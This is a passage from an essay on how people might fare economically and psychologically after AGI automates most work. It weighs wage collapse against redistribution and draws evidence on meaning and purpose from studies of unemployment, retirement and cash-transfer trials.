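All of this assumes people have an income from the machines. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, are confident that most will. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have a stake in this conclusion, but they make a serious case. They expect wages to collapse, perhaps to less than a person needs to survive, while most people become much richer through investments and government payments.

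Restrepo is more optimistic about wages. He argues that workers could always set up an area without AGI and produce what they used to, so their total pay can't fall below its old level. This argument fails if they also need scarce land or energy, because they would have to outbid the machines' owners for it. Barnett and colleagues' prediction therefore makes most sense if machines and people compete for the same resources.

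Barnett and colleagues still expect people to do well, mostly because of historical precedent. Children once worked on farms and in factories because their families needed the money. As machines made families richer, children went to school instead, and societies came to see child labor as wrong. Governments also spend more on people who don't work as countries get richer. In developed countries, public social spending has risen from less than a tenth of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent. Barnett and colleagues also argue that rich people would have abolished progressive income taxes long ago if they could block redistribution.

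By one estimate, if American GDP and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. But most federal revenue now comes from taxes on personal income and payrolls, which fall largely on wages. If wages collapsed, the government would have to tax capital far more heavily than it does today for revenue to grow tenfold. Owners of capital would resist that more strongly than they resist current taxes, because they would be paying for nearly all government spending.

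People who worry about lost bargaining power think the history is misleading. Throughout the period when social spending grew, governments and employers needed workers, and a general strike could bring a country to a halt. In the last row of the table above, half the population could stop working and output would fall by only half a percent, so a strike would threaten nobody. The Intelligence Curse essays also raise this worry. The child labor example doesn't answer it, since children who stopped working had parents who loved them and could support them.

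Stevenson warns that economic gains can take decades to reach workers. During the early Industrial Revolution in Britain, from roughly 1760 to 1840, output per person grew while wages barely rose. A typical worker born at the start of that period had stopped working before industrialization made people like them better off. Workers eventually did better, helped by labor movements and new laws, but they could disrupt production, and people in a post-AGI economy might lack that power.

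In a democracy, people whose work is worthless would still have the same vote as the owner of a data center, and pensioners already win generous treatment without being able to strike. Barnett and colleagues limit their reassurance to citizens of rich democracies, for whom it is fairly convincing, but it is much less so for people elsewhere. Their example is Qatar, where citizens get minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce there and get few of these benefits. The migrants stand for machines in the comparison, but a garment worker in Bangladesh who lost a job to AI might also miss out on such benefits because they are not a citizen of a rich country.

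### Money, status and purpose

If the money does reach everyone, Stevenson expects it to make people more satisfied with their lives. People with higher incomes are more satisfied, both within countries and between them, and there is no clear income at which this stops. Each doubling of income goes with about the same gain in satisfaction, so an extra dollar raises satisfaction most for someone who has little. A broadly shared gain from AI would therefore raise average satisfaction much more than one that went mainly to the rich.

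In surveys from 132 countries, people in poorer countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that the difference disappeared once they took religion into account, so money probably doesn't reduce people's sense of meaning, but it doesn't seem to add much to it either. In Japanese surveys, *ikigai*, or what makes life worth living, has a weaker link with income than life satisfaction does. People who volunteer and take part in their communities report more *ikigai*, though people with a strong sense of purpose may also be more likely to volunteer.

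Stevenson therefore worries less about a shortage of work than of respected roles. As physical strength lost its value in the labor market, many men lost their position as the family's provider, and some withdrew from their families and neighborhoods. Stevenson proposes giving more recognition to parents, carers, coaches, neighbors and others whose contribution doesn't depend on a wage. This is a sensible aim, but people can't simply decide to admire something. The kibbutz gave its best workers status through unpaid leadership positions, which worked because the members agreed on what counted as a contribution.

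Marinescu shares the concern and thinks a society can replace lost income more easily than lost purpose. Marinescu draws on the philosopher John Danaher, who describes two ways automation could harm people who no longer need to work. What they do may stop making a difference to the world, so they can't take pride in it. They may also lose chances to do something valuable for others. Marinescu's model of a meaningful life is the hero of the film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets in Tokyo with great care and enjoys his routine. Marinescu argues that the cleaner's attitude matters more than the job. But he knows that people use those toilets, and the same attitude might seem rather sad if a robot had already cleaned them that morning.

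Some economists fear that people would lose their drive. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, quotes Alfred Marshall's 1890 claim that "man rapidly degenerates unless he has some hard work to do". Daron Acemoglu argues that redistribution without good jobs would leave people without "a viable social purpose". The American cash trial gives this view some support, since recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure and their gain in well-being soon faded. Artists in Ireland and shopkeepers in Kenya did more with the money, but they had something they wanted to do.

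Susskind replies that the link between work and meaning varies widely. Philosophers in ancient Greece thought manual work was beneath a citizen. In a recent survey of 17 rich countries, only a quarter of people mentioned their job when asked what made their lives meaningful. Nearly 40 percent of British workers think their work contributes nothing meaningful to the world. Those workers might not miss their jobs much if they kept the income.

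### What unemployment and retirement suggest

Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, and Susskind reports that the loss of income explains only part of the difference. The classic case is Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. The villagers had far more time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political parties. Marie Jahoda and colleagues, who studied the village, noticed that the men also walked more slowly.

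Losing a job can also shorten lives. Marinescu cites a study by Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter of experienced male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Their death rate in the following year was 50 to 100 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. But mortality tended to rise most among the men whose earnings fell furthest, so lost income may have caused much of the harm. The villagers of Marienthal were desperately poor too, so neither group shows what happens to people who lose their work but keep their standard of living.

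Retirees are a closer comparison, and most of them are fine. Stevenson cites research by Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans (2021), who found that Americans with lower incomes gained a sense of purpose when they retired. *Changing Identity*, by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014), uses German surveys that followed the same people over time to study those who went straight from unemployment into retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became substantially more satisfied with their lives. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects retired people to work.

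This suggests that unemployed people suffer partly because they aren't doing what others expect of them. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) supports this. In British data, unemployed men were less unhappy when more people around them were also out of work. If so, studies of unemployment make a post-AGI economy look worse than it would be, because hardly anyone would have a job and there would be little shame in lacking one. People should also find it easier to replace the company of colleagues when their neighbors are free on weekdays.

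The evidence from retirement is encouraging, but it is of little use for predicting how people who never start work would fare. Retirees can feel that they have earned their rest, and many have a career to look back on. A 25-year-old who had never been needed would have neither advantage, and would be in a new position. Marienthal is also a reason for caution, because being out of work was normal there and people still became apathetic. The comparison is imperfect, since they had also lost their income and hoped to get their jobs back.

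Susskind points out that the choice of policy depends partly on these questions. A universal basic income replaces a lost wage and leaves people to find purpose for themselves. A job guarantee, in which the state offers work to anyone who wants it, is meant to replace both the wage and the purpose. The Rohingya refugees who preferred an unpaid job to extra cash show that even a small job can be worth having. But they were collecting information that researchers wanted, whereas a guaranteed job in a post-AGI economy might be more like processing permits in an overstaffed Kuwaiti office. The people doing it would probably know that a machine could do the work much faster.
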